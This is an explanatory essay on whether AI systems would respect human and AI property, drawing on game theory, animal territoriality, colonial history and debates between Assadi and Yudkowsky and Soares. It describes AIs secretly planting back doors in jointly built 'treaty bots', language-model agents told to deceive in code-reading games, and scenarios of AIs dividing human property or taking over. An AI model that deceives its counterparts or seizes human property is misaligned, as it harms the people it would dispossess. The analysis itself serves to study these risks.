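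Programs may be able to cooperate with only partial information about each other. In another simulation, Duclaux and colleagues gave programs imperfect information about which of the eight programs they were facing. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would choose to cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80% and the information removed 47% of the programs' uncertainty, both players defected in every equilibrium. When the information removed 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. An AI facing an unfamiliar mind would find this harder, since it would have no list of eight possible opponents.

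Jointly built agents raise a similar problem. Assadi uses the term "treaty bot" for an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He warns that one party could secretly build in a weakness or back door that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to be unable to check such designs, but a weak AI dealing with a much stronger one could be just as helpless. Greater intelligence on both sides might not help, since it would make flaws easier to hide as well as to find.

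With an outside enforcer, AIs would have less need to inspect each other's minds. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) proposes that language-model agents write down their agreements, in anything from runnable code to plain language, so that an outside authority can see what they agreed and intervene correctly. But such an authority would be close to a court, and a court could also protect the AIs' property.

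### Language models in games with visible code

Programs used to be bad at interpreting each other's source code. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each program received its opponent's code, but the three most successful programs ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested them on 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

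Newer models would probably do better, but the test was easier than the task AIs would face. People wrote these programs to play the game well, whereas an AI planning to cheat would write code to mislead its readers. Even an error rate of one in eight would be too high for an AI about to hand over everything it had.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some were told to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each match lasted ten rounds. In each round after the first, an agent could study its opponent's last program before writing a new one, and the new program could itself read the opponent's current code.

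The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple rules that mostly repaid cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Such rules can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when nobody can read code, so this experiment is only weak evidence that readable code helps. When the researchers simulated populations in which the more successful types spread, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

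Their other game is closer to a test of property. Two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour, and loses two points whenever the other player takes a coin of that colour. In the simulated populations for this game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff drove out both the honest and the deceptive agents. Being able to read each other's programs didn't give the honest agents a lasting advantage. But the result comes from ten runs per pairing with a single model, and the agents couldn't make their programs permanent.

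Lin and colleagues report more success with language models that repeatedly rewrite their code in response to each other's. Their agents solved several coordination games and a task in which players gather food together. Players in such games gain by helping each other, so binding promises matter less than they would between rivals.

Glass's own experiment used strategies in plain language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model makes the decision by reading both players' strategies and applying the dictator's. Nine strategies played in both roles against each other and against themselves. The winning strategy shares with exactly those players who would share with it. "Always share" came eighth, and "always take" came last. Two other language models judged the same 81 decisions and agreed with the first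 on 79 and 78 of them.

The next two strategies differ in how they treat players who always share. One refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters, so it punishes players who always share. The other refuses to share with anyone who would take from them. Glass simulated strong competition from 2,000 random starting mixes of the nine strategies. In about 80% of runs, "always share" nearly went extinct, and in about 20% it survived under protection. Cooperation was stable in both cases, and the starting mix determined which one occurred.

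The judge in this experiment removed two of the main difficulties. When two players each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies, and the judge chose sharing. The judge also applied the same strategy that the other player's side could read, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. Without a judge they both trusted, AIs would have to solve both problems themselves.

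## The view that AIs will respect one another's property but not ours

Property among AIs could be stable and efficient and still leave people with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they suppose for the sake of argument that many AIs will need something like property and a rule of law. Two AIs could agree on what each owns and promise not to take the other's things without a trade, but that deal wouldn't require them to count humans as owners. If humans couldn't resist much, the two AIs could divide the Earth between themselves.

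Assadi answers that other AIs would fear being next, since an AI that robs us shows them what it might do to them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would still trust him with your own eggs, because everybody knows that the rule against stealing doesn't cover hens. They think other AIs would see an AI that took our land in much the same way.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, describes human honour as a set of emotions that sometimes make people keep a bargain even when the other side has nothing more to offer. An AI could get the benefits of keeping its deals without those emotions. If so, other AIs might learn little about how it would treat them from how it treats humans.

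The hen example depends on how many of the AIs that wouldn't rob other AIs would still rob humans. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of AIs would rob other AIs if they could, and that all of these would also rob humans. If the other 90% would rob humans too, then seeing an AI rob a human leaves the chance that it would rob AIs at 10%. But if only 5% of those other AIs would rob humans, the chance rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69%, and other AIs should stop dealing with the robber.

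So other AIs will treat an AI that robs us as untrustworthy only if they expect trustworthy AIs to leave us alone. That expectation can sustain itself, because trustworthy AIs have a reason not to rob us if doing so would lose them trading partners. The opposite expectation can also sustain itself, since AIs that lose no partners by robbing us don't have that reason to hold back. AIs that could read one another's minds wouldn't need to judge one another by conduct.

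### Mice, ants and pigs

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would keep treating us as owners for long. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. Nobody could say when the human residents would take over or what government they would set up, but Yudkowsky and Soares would confidently predict that the mice end up with little or no real power.

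People might let the mice keep one small park for centuries, and Assadi expects the human share of wealth to end up small, more like the park. But humans own nearly everything now, so AIs would first have to go through a period when the human share is much more like the city.

Assadi also questions the comparison with animals. He borrows AI researcher Katja Grace's argument that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them. If ants understood wages, we could hire them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs can talk to us, so that obstacle to trade doesn't apply to them.

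Filan objected on AXRP that AIs might have an ability that we lack and that matters as much as language. He added that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought their treatment of pigs might affect how AIs treat them, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, even though they know the argument. This is at least slight evidence that fear of being treated the same way is a weak motive.

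### Why efficiency doesn't settle who owns what

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Suppose a river can either cool an AI's data centre or water a human farmer's crops. Using it is worth 100 a year to the AI and 40 to the farmer.

| Owner at the start | Who uses the river | AI's gain | Farmer's gain |
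|---|---|---|---|
| **Farmer** | AI, for a payment of 70 | 30 | 70 |
| **AI** | AI | 100 | 0 |

If the farmer owns the river, the AI will pay him something between 40 and 100 for it. The figures in the table are for an equal split of the gain. If the AI owns the river, it will keep it, because the farmer can offer at most 40. The river cools the data centre either way, and the farmer's and the AI's gains add up to 100.

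AIs could take everything we own and still have a perfectly efficient economy. If an AI took a river from a farmer, giving it back would help the farmer but hurt the AI, so efficiency doesn't require it.

The AI would spend up to 70 a year to become the river's owner, and fighting over it would be as wasteful as buying weapons before merger talks. Avoiding that waste gives AIs a reason to leave existing ownership alone, but a weak one if they can win without spending much.

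Coase's result also assumes that what people will pay doesn't depend much on how rich they are. A farmer who would die without the river might refuse any price for it if he owned it, but have only 40 to offer if the AI owned it. Who used the river would then depend on who owned it first. People who owned nothing could be outbid for food and water in an economy that was still efficient.

AIs might have an argument for excluding us from property rights when bargaining is difficult. If an AI wants to build a solar farm on land owned by 10,000 people, a few of them may hold out for a very high price. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026), an opinion piece about personal data, accepts that millions of small owners can't each negotiate, and proposes intermediaries, standard terms and class actions. Landowners could use intermediaries too, though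 they would need one that the AI couldn't win over.

### What colonial powers did

European colonisation is the closest precedent for the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. According to Open Casebook, a property law textbook, colonising nations settled their claims against one another by war, treaty and customary law. They recognised the rights of indigenous people, if at all, only as a matter of convenience.

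In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, a US Supreme Court case of 1823, Chief Justice John Marshall explained how the European powers divided American land. They all wanted it but did not want to fight one another for it, so they agreed that discovering land gave a government title to it against every other European government. In 1496 the English king let the Cabots claim any country "then unknown to all Christian people", which respected the claims of other Christian rulers and ignored the people who lived there. Kings also respected their own subjects' titles. Charles II very much wanted Maine, but after its owners sold it to Massachusetts, he did not dare contest the colony's right to the land.

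Nothing in Marshall's account suggests that taking native land made a king look like a thief to other kings. But although the kings accepted the same rule, they fought over who had discovered what. The English and the Dutch settled their dispute by force, and Britain and France fought a long war that ended in 1763. AIs that divided up our property might fight similar wars, and that risk would give them a reason to leave it alone.

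The exclusion was also incomplete. Tribes kept a right to live on their land but could sell it only to the power that claimed discovery. Economists have observed, according to a modern note to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh* (the same case), that this let the government buy at the lowest possible prices. If land is worth 10 to a tribe and 50 to each of several buyers, competition pushes the price towards 50, but a single buyer can offer 11. AIs could agree not to compete for human property and get most of its value without seizing anything.

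Writers on AI risk have used colonial history as a warning. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) draws on the conquistadors, though Kokotajlo stresses that he is no historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. Assadi replied on AXRP that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left.

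Princely states survived across about two fifths of India, but the British annexed several others, including Jhansi and Awadh, in the decade before the rebellion of 1857. After the rebellion, the Crown promised to respect the remaining princes' treaties. Fear of another revolt explains this promise at least as well as concern for property in general.

Assadi's other examples also involve people the conquerors needed. He says the Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to run. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Humans who lived off their savings would have no work to tax and might not be able to revolt, so these cases give little support to the idea that AIs would spare them.

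### Indian Removal and Tasmania

Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from American Indians than most conquerors take, but doubts that this served its interests. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could then acquire the rest. Andrew Jackson broke treaties and forced the Cherokees and others to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this gave tribes further west good reason to distrust American offers, and that their distrust made later wars worse.

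The contrast between the two presidents is weaker than Assadi suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Indian title to all land in the state. The next year Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then give up land to pay it off. On AXRP, Assadi called the plan a "semi-coerced sale" and said he was not an expert on this history.

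Removal was also profitable for many of its supporters. It opened up excellent cotton land, and prospectors had found gold in Cherokee country. Georgia gave Cherokee land by lottery to white citizens, who could buy and sell it like any other land. Taking the Cherokees' property may have ruined America's reputation with other tribes, but it did not cause white Americans' own property rights to collapse.

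Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians for about 12,000 years, and they had lost many technologies. He says they had no authorities for the British to negotiate with. The British killed many Tasmanians in a war and moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most died.

But George Arthur, the governor during the war, later said the British had made a fatal error by not making a treaty at the start. His agent George Augustus Robinson talked many of the survivors into leaving. If the British could have negotiated earlier and didn't, Tasmania is more worrying for humans than Assadi's account of it, because being able to talk to a much stronger group would not be enough to make it bargain with us.

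### One law for Amazon and an ice-cream seller

Assadi replies that very unequal parties can live under one system of property. Amazon uses legal arrangements and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach might not understand after ten years of teaching, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. On AXRP he added the condition that both parties must have "originated in the same system of property rights", unlike the Tasmanians and the British.

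However, Amazon and the seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them. If Amazon's managers robbed him, he could call the police. People would have no such protection from AIs that were stronger than every state, or that ran the courts and the police themselves. A much stronger AI would also have less to fear from a fight.

*Governing Through Owners* (2020) argues that when a state formalises property rights, it also gains the power to define how far they reach, which often makes owners more vulnerable to the state. AIs that wrote our property law could likewise take a good deal from us by amending it.

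The removal of the Cherokees shows that a shared law can fail to protect people when nobody enforces it. By the late 1820s the Cherokees had a written constitution, and many of them farmed much as their white neighbours did. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Jackson didn't enforce it, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokees out.

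The third party can't be the whole explanation, though, because a state has no police above it and many states still leave small owners alone. These states depend on voters and taxpayers, and they may fear the economic damage that Assadi describes. Only that fear would protect humans who had no effective vote and too little income to be worth taxing.

### Gradual entry or sudden contact

The two sides mainly disagree about whether many kinds of AI will join our economy gradually or a separate, much stronger group of AIs will appear. Assadi expects gradual entry because AIs' strengths differ from ours. In January 2026, when he wrote, the best models could solve mathematical olympiad problems but still struggled to book flights. He expects AIs and humans to need each other for some time and to work in mixed organisations, so there would be no single moment when AIs went from too primitive for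 our economy to too advanced for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if there were several AIs, they would think so fast that we would seem "little more than statues" to them. Assadi told AXRP that even if AIs had property rights, he would put the risk of human extinction, slavery or something similar at roughly 5–10%, largely because a single AI might still rise too fast for property to restrain it. He put the risk at perhaps twice that if AIs didn't have property rights.

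Gradual entry could help create the expectation that trustworthy AIs leave human property alone. In the early years, an AI that robbed people would lose customers and face the police. AIs would also have bought much of their property from humans, so denying that humans could own things would cast doubt on their own titles. In Marshall's case, the losing side had bought land directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw tribes, and the court refused to recognise the purchase. But AIs could avoid this problem by agreeing to honour every title an AI held on a certain date.

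Having many AIs also increases the chance that one of them starts taking things. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying, and that the others would have less reason to hold back once one had done it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 AIs acting independently tries is 39%. Assadi thought the AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

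Even a peaceful and gradual transition might leave humans with little influence. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares us to the landed aristocracies of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. New wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to newcomers. Some readers replied that the nobles' heirs are still rich, and others that this counts only the families who survived. If the heirs did keep comfortable fortunes, the example fits Hanson's picture of human retirement quite well, though they kept them under governments that other people controlled.

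So far, AIs have entered the economy as property, not as owners. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that ownership has traditionally relied on tracing things to their owners. This becomes harder when an AI can copy itself and do business independently. Assadi warns that AIs without rights might come to see themselves as one side against humans, and compares them to the slaves whose revolts ended in massacres of free people. An AI could work in human firms for years and still own nothing it would lose if property rights collapsed.

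## Whether property arises without law or goodwill

Courts and police protect most human property, and most people also think that stealing is wrong. AIs that were stronger than any state and had no moral objection to theft would respect ownership only if doing so served their goals. Biologists face a similar question in explaining why animals often leave one another's nests and territories alone without courts to make them.

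### Hawks, doves and owners

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species rarely injure each other badly when they fight. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) recounts that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had argued that animals hold back for the good of the species. Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for a benefit to the individual animal. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative does better. Successful strategies spread among animals because those using them leave more offspring. Among AIs, they could spread through training or because other AIs copied them.

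*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the standard example, the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. Two Doves share it, and a Dove that meets a Hawk runs away. Two Hawks fight until one is injured, losing *C*, and the other takes the prize, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2.

Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 6. Two Hawks then average −1 each, and two Doves average 2 each. A lone Hawk among Doves gets 4, which is more than the Doves get. But if everyone else is a Hawk, a lone Dove does better than they do, because it runs away and gets 0 instead of −1. The population therefore settles at two thirds Hawks and one third Doves, and everyone averages only two thirds of a point.

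Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker later added a strategy called Bourgeois, which fights if it is the owner and yields if it is not. If each animal is the owner in half of its contests, the row player averages:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Once everyone is Bourgeois, each earns 2 points, while a Hawk would earn 1.5 and a Dove 1, so nobody gains by switching. The rule can also start on its own. In the mixed population of Hawks and Doves, a lone Bourgeois earns two thirds of a point, the same as everyone else, and it earns more than they do once it sometimes meets other Bourgeois. Agents with no law and no concern for one another can therefore arrive at something like ownership, which triples what they earned in the mixed population.

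This depends on fights being harmful enough. If an injury takes away only 2, two Hawks average 1, but a Hawk in a Bourgeois population averages 2.5, while Bourgeois players average 2 with each other. Hawks therefore take over, and everyone ends up with 1. In general, Bourgeois is stable only if an injury does more harm than the prize is worth. If it does less, respect for owners can't last, even though it would be better for everyone.

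### Why owners win and newcomers don't

The same reasoning supports the opposite rule, under which newcomers fight and owners yield. In a population that follows this rule, a player who also follows it earns 2, a Hawk earns 1.5 and a Dove earns 1. A Bourgeois earns only 0.5, because both players fight when it is the owner and both yield when it is the newcomer. If a population starts with a mix of the two rules, whichever rule more than half follow spreads, much as with driving on the left or right.

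Yet Berger and De Silva (2021) point out in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* that the opposite rule is almost unknown in nature. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) argue in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* that its rarity shows the classic model leaves out something important. They note that the model assumes both animals always know which one is the owner.

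It also ignores the contests that come later. Under the opposite rule, a newcomer that takes a territory becomes its owner and has to give it up to the next newcomer. If newcomers arrive often, nobody keeps a territory long enough to use it. An AI that had to hand over its power station to the next newcomer would have no reason to build one.

Owners may also value a thing more than newcomers do. Suppose the prize is worth 8 to the owner and 4 to an equally strong newcomer, and an injury still subtracts 6. The owner gains 1 on average from fighting a determined newcomer, so it should never yield, while the newcomer loses 1 on average from fighting a determined owner and should yield. Respect for owners is then the only stable rule, because the opposite rule would require owners to yield.

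In experiments, people often demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, models this effect as respect for property where no legal institution enforces it. Eswaran and Neary reach a similar result in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Emergence of Property Rights*. In their model, preferences evolve so that whoever holds or made a thing values it more than others do, and puts more effort into keeping it than others put into taking it.

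This explanation would be more convincing if the endowment effect were built into all humans. But Evonomics, an online magazine, reports that in trading experiments with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, isolated groups showed no such effect. Those who lived near a village that trades with tourists were nearly 30% less likely to swap the item they had been given. Markets may have made people attached to their possessions, rather than that attachment giving rise to markets.

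AIs could have a more practical reason to value what they already hold. An AI that has spent months adapting its software to a particular data centre would lose that work by moving. It would lose little by leaving standard machines that run any program equally well.

### What animals do

The best-known evidence for Bourgeois comes from the speckled wood, a butterfly whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The Bet On It blog post *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property* quotes Gintis's account of experiments by the biologist Nick Davies near Oxford. A male already in a patch always drove off an intruder, even if he had been there only a few seconds. When Davies tricked two males into each behaving as the first arrival, their contest lasted ten times as long as usual.

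Later work didn't confirm this. According to Leimar and McNamara, when an owner left his patch and another male moved in, the first owner usually returned and won it back in a contest. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a patch kept up the contest for longer and so won more often. Leimar and McNamara conclude that, among animals, owners tend to win mainly because they are better fighters or want the resource more.

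The butterflies may not meet the conditions for the Bourgeois rule. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) found that males with a sunlit patch mated about twice as often as males without one. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* describes the contests as circling and chasing, with no apparent physical attack. When the prize is large and the risk of injury is small, the model predicts fighting, unless long chases take a lot of time or energy.

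Spiders are harder to classify. *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* lists social spiders among the animals that respect owners, whereas *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* mentions certain spiders as a possible case of the opposite rule, that owners give way. The species usually proposed is the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its crevice may run into another's, and the occupant leaves without a fight to look for a new one. A single disturbance can make much of the colony change places. A displaced spider can easily find another crevice because its neighbours will also move, so this may be one of the few settings in which the opposite rule does little harm. Size decides who takes over a web among the orb-web spiders studied by Gan, Liu and colleagues (2015) in *Prey interception drives web invasion and spider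 size determines successful web takeover*.

Even where owners win, animals have only part of what people call property. A butterfly holds a patch of sunlight while he sits in it, but can't sell it or rent it to another butterfly. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, adds that people seldom keep what they are the first to get hold of, and usually pass it on to their community, to someone in command, or to whoever has a contractual title to it. A miner doesn't own the copper he digs up, for instance, and the Bourgeois rule can't explain why he hands it over.

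### Unequal strength

So far both sides have had an equal chance of winning. If an intruder wins with probability *p*, attacking an owner that resists gains it *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. This is positive when

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

If the prize is worth 4 and an injury loses 6, the intruder should attack when its chance of winning is above 0.6. Likewise, the owner should fight a determined intruder when its own chance is above 0.6, which means the intruder's chance is below 0.4. A convention decides who gets the prize only when the intruder's chance is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the stronger side gets it, regardless of who was there first.

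A moderate advantage in strength is enough for an intruder to stop respecting an owner's property. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, an intruder needs to be only one and a half times as strong as the owner to reach the threshold of a 0.6 chance of winning. If an injury reduced an agent's payoff by 36 instead of 6, the threshold would be 0.9 and the intruder would have to be nine times as strong. Agents can therefore be more unequal and still respect one another's property when fights are more destructive.

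Experiments with hamadryas baboons, which Gintis cites, fit this picture quite well. Researchers gave a food can to a low-ranking baboon and five minutes later let in a higher-ranking one that had been watching. Males never took the can from other males, but dominant females took it from lower-ranking females about half the time. The females tended to leave it when the gap in rank was one or two, and to take it when the gap was three or more.

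What agents stand to lose also depends on what they have. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that evolution won't favour respect for a rule that always puts an animal on the losing side. A male that will never breed unless he wins a territory has little to lose from an injury. Leimar and McNamara describe the extreme case of newly emerged honeybee queens. At most one can inherit the colony, so they fight to the death even though they are probably related.

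AIs that owned nothing would be in much the same position as Grafen's landless male, which supports Assadi's proposal to let AIs earn and own things. But *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) found that even between equally strong agents, respect for possessions is stable only if their holdings aren't too unequal, so letting AIs own a very small share might not be enough to make them respect others' property.

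### Division by force

Agents that ignored ownership would not necessarily divide things badly. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society in which a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one. Suppose three AIs want a dam, a port and a mine, but each can use only one. The strongest takes the dam, its favorite. The second strongest also prefers the dam but takes the port, and the weakest gets the mine.

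This outcome is efficient. The strongest already has its favourite, the dam, and would be worse off losing it. The second strongest has the best of what is left, and so on down the line. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a market can give the same result. If buyers want only houses and have different amounts of gold, the richest gets the house he would have taken as the strongest, the second richest gets the house he would have taken as the second strongest, and so on.

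The model is partly a satire on economics lectures that praise markets for being efficient, but its assumptions also show when force would be wasteful. It assumes that taking things uses no resources, everyone knows who is stronger, and nobody forms alliances. It also assumes that each agent can use only a limited amount, unlike an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible. Without that limit, the strongest agent would take everything, which would still be efficient.

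The basic model also fixes the total to be divided. Piccione and Rubinstein consider production too, and Piccione warns that force may then lead to waste. If the strongest agent can make what it wants in several ways, it has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most useful materials for others. A more familiar problem is that a weaker AI won't spend 6 on a solar farm worth 10 if it expects a stronger one to take it. So the main advantage of property over force is that it makes agents more willing to build.

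A common objection to the jungle is that it wastes resources on conflict. Rubinstein replies that markets have trade costs of their own, and that the weaker side can hand things over without a fight if both sides know who is stronger. AIs that could inspect each other's strength might therefore seize things with less fighting than people do, though this information would not give them property rights.

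### People who could steal

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people create ownership when nobody enforces it. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), participants could earn more by specialising in one product and trading it for others, but anyone could take anyone else's goods at no cost. Some sessions also gave participants ways to protect their goods.

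Property emerged in some groups but not others. It emerged where people organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the rest that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Private protection made outcomes worse on average, perhaps because people who could guard their goods saw less need to win one another's trust.

Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a classroom version in which students took things from one another while they joked, coaxed and scolded in a chat room. Talking gave these groups a way to switch together from stealing to trading, which no participant could have done alone. The Hawk–Dove game has no stage in which players can talk.

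In a similar economy, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* compared people with simple software agents tuned to behave as people do when an outside authority protects property. When theft was possible, the agents failed to predict what people did, because people invented a convention that the agents didn't have. In five of the six sessions, participants agreed to take from each other. One took the goods she needed and the other took his in return, which turned the "theft" into a trade. The agents hadn't been able to invent this convention, but they adopted it once the researcher added it to the software as an option.

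In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson ran an experiment with three separate villages that had to trade to get a good available only from abroad. Participants who had started without enforced property rights were worse at specialising and at trading over long distances. If the same is true of AIs, starting without enforced property rights could leave them with a poor system for some time, even if a better one was possible.

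All these participants had grown up with private property, so the experiments don't show that strategy alone would have led them to it. Language models have learned from text by people with the same upbringing, so simulated societies of these models have the same limitation.

### When ownership is worth its cost

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that property develops when the gains from it exceed the costs of setting it up and enforcing it. He used the example of the Montagnais, who hunted beaver in Labrador. While they hunted only for their own food and clothing, one family's hunting hardly affected another's. Then European traders began to buy furs, hunting increased, and a family that spared young beavers was leaving them for other hunters. The Montagnais divided the forest into family territories. On the southwestern plains, animals roamed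 over huge distances, so territories would have been much harder to police, and the people there didn't create them.

So AIs might own chips, which are valuable and easy to count, and leave sunlight in deep space unowned until they had a use for it. However, someone has to take on the burden of setting up the boundaries, and people may disagree about who should get what. Fitzpatrick (2006) argues in *Evolution and Chaos in Property Rights Systems* that theories like Demsetz's are too optimistic. In many developing countries, resources became more valuable but ended up open to everyone, while laws, customs and private agreements conflicted over who controlled them.

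Sharing can be the better rule when luck is uneven. A hunter who makes a kill on one day in four has no fresh meat on the other three. Five such hunters who share go without on only about one day in four, because 0.75⁵ is 0.24. Sharing also needs rules. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the owner of the arrow that first hit an animal had to distribute the meat. Hunters often lent one another arrows, so the owner might not have been on the hunt.

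People can discover reciprocal sharing without instructions. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) studied participants whose supplies ran high and low at different times. Participants could give resources to others, try to take them, or resist at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking, but over time they moved to giving voluntarily and getting something back later. AIs whose demand for computing power peaks at different hours might pool their machines in the same way.

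Whether property arises may also depend on how much agents know about each other's goods. *Fair Territory* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 1998) presents an evolutionary model in which a norm of equity is stable and efficient when both sides have the same information, while private property may arise when only each agent knows what it holds. AIs that could check one another's holdings might therefore settle on fair shares instead of private property.

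In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed a shared resource for centuries. One was Törbel, a Swiss village where a 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers owned their gardens, vineyards and hay meadows privately. High pasture yields little per hectare and would have been expensive to fence, so their choice of what to share fits Demsetz's theory. Ostrom found that lasting commons usually had clear limits on who could use them, users who monitored one another, and penalties that started small. She also described fisheries and irrigation systems where shared management failed.

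AIs could monitor a commons with little effort, but copying would make it hard to limit the number of users. Suppose ten AIs each get a tenth of a shared data centre. If one of them makes nine copies of itself and each copy claims a share, it controls 10 of 19 shares, more than half. Private ownership avoids this problem, because copying an AI doesn't create more machines for it to own. Törbel's rule avoided it too, because a family's share depended on its supply of hay, which didn't increase when it had another son.

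### How AIs would change the odds

Backups make losing a fight less harmful. A badly injured animal may die, but an AI with a copy elsewhere survives the loss of the machines it was fighting with. If backups cut *C* from 6 to 2 and the prize is still worth 4, the chance of winning needed to justify an attack falls from 60% to about 33%. Two equal AIs would then fight over everything, and even a somewhat weaker AI would gain by attacking an owner that resists. Backups would reduce the harm less if fights destroyed expensive hardware, since a saved program still needs something to run on.

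Attacks are less attractive when owners can defend their property with few resources. An intruder with a 0.9 chance of winning gains 3 on average in the original example, so a defence will keep it away if getting past would use up more than 3. Encrypting data takes very few resources and can make a stolen copy useless. There is no known way to protect a solar farm as easily, so AIs' ownership of data might be more secure than their ownership of land.

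Defending property can deter thieves even when it stops few thefts. Hinsch and Komdeur's *Punish the thief* (2017) found that if some owners defend more fiercely than others and thieves can find out which, thieves become cautious and owners become fiercer in response. But Berger and De Silva found that too much information can undo this deterrence. In their model, fighting back hurts an owner more than giving in, so it is worthwhile only for the reputation it earns, and intruders lose a little by checking that reputation.

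Respect for property often spreads when intruders can see only an owner's last response to an intrusion, provided fights do enough harm. When intruders can see a long record, owners learn to fight just often enough that theft brings no gain, which was 40% of the time in one simulation. Once owners all behave much alike, checking their records isn't worth the effort, so intruders stop checking. Owners who never fight then do no worse than the others and become more common, until theft is worthwhile again and takes over. In that simulation, a record of 35 past responses was enough to cause the collapse. AIs may keep far longer records, but if checking them took no effort, intruders would have no reason to stop checking.

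Large gaps in strength are the most serious problem for humans. If an AI would win 99 fights in 100 against us, resistance deters it only if losing would do it more than 99 times as much harm as the prize is worth. We could rarely do that much damage. If the prize is worth 4 and the injury from losing is 6, such an AI gains 3.9 on average by attacking. It would leave us alone only if winning also harmed it, for example because other owners stopped trusting it, as Assadi expects. Here, any such penalty above 4, the full value of the prize, would deter it however weak we were.

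## How far private property falls short of the best arrangement

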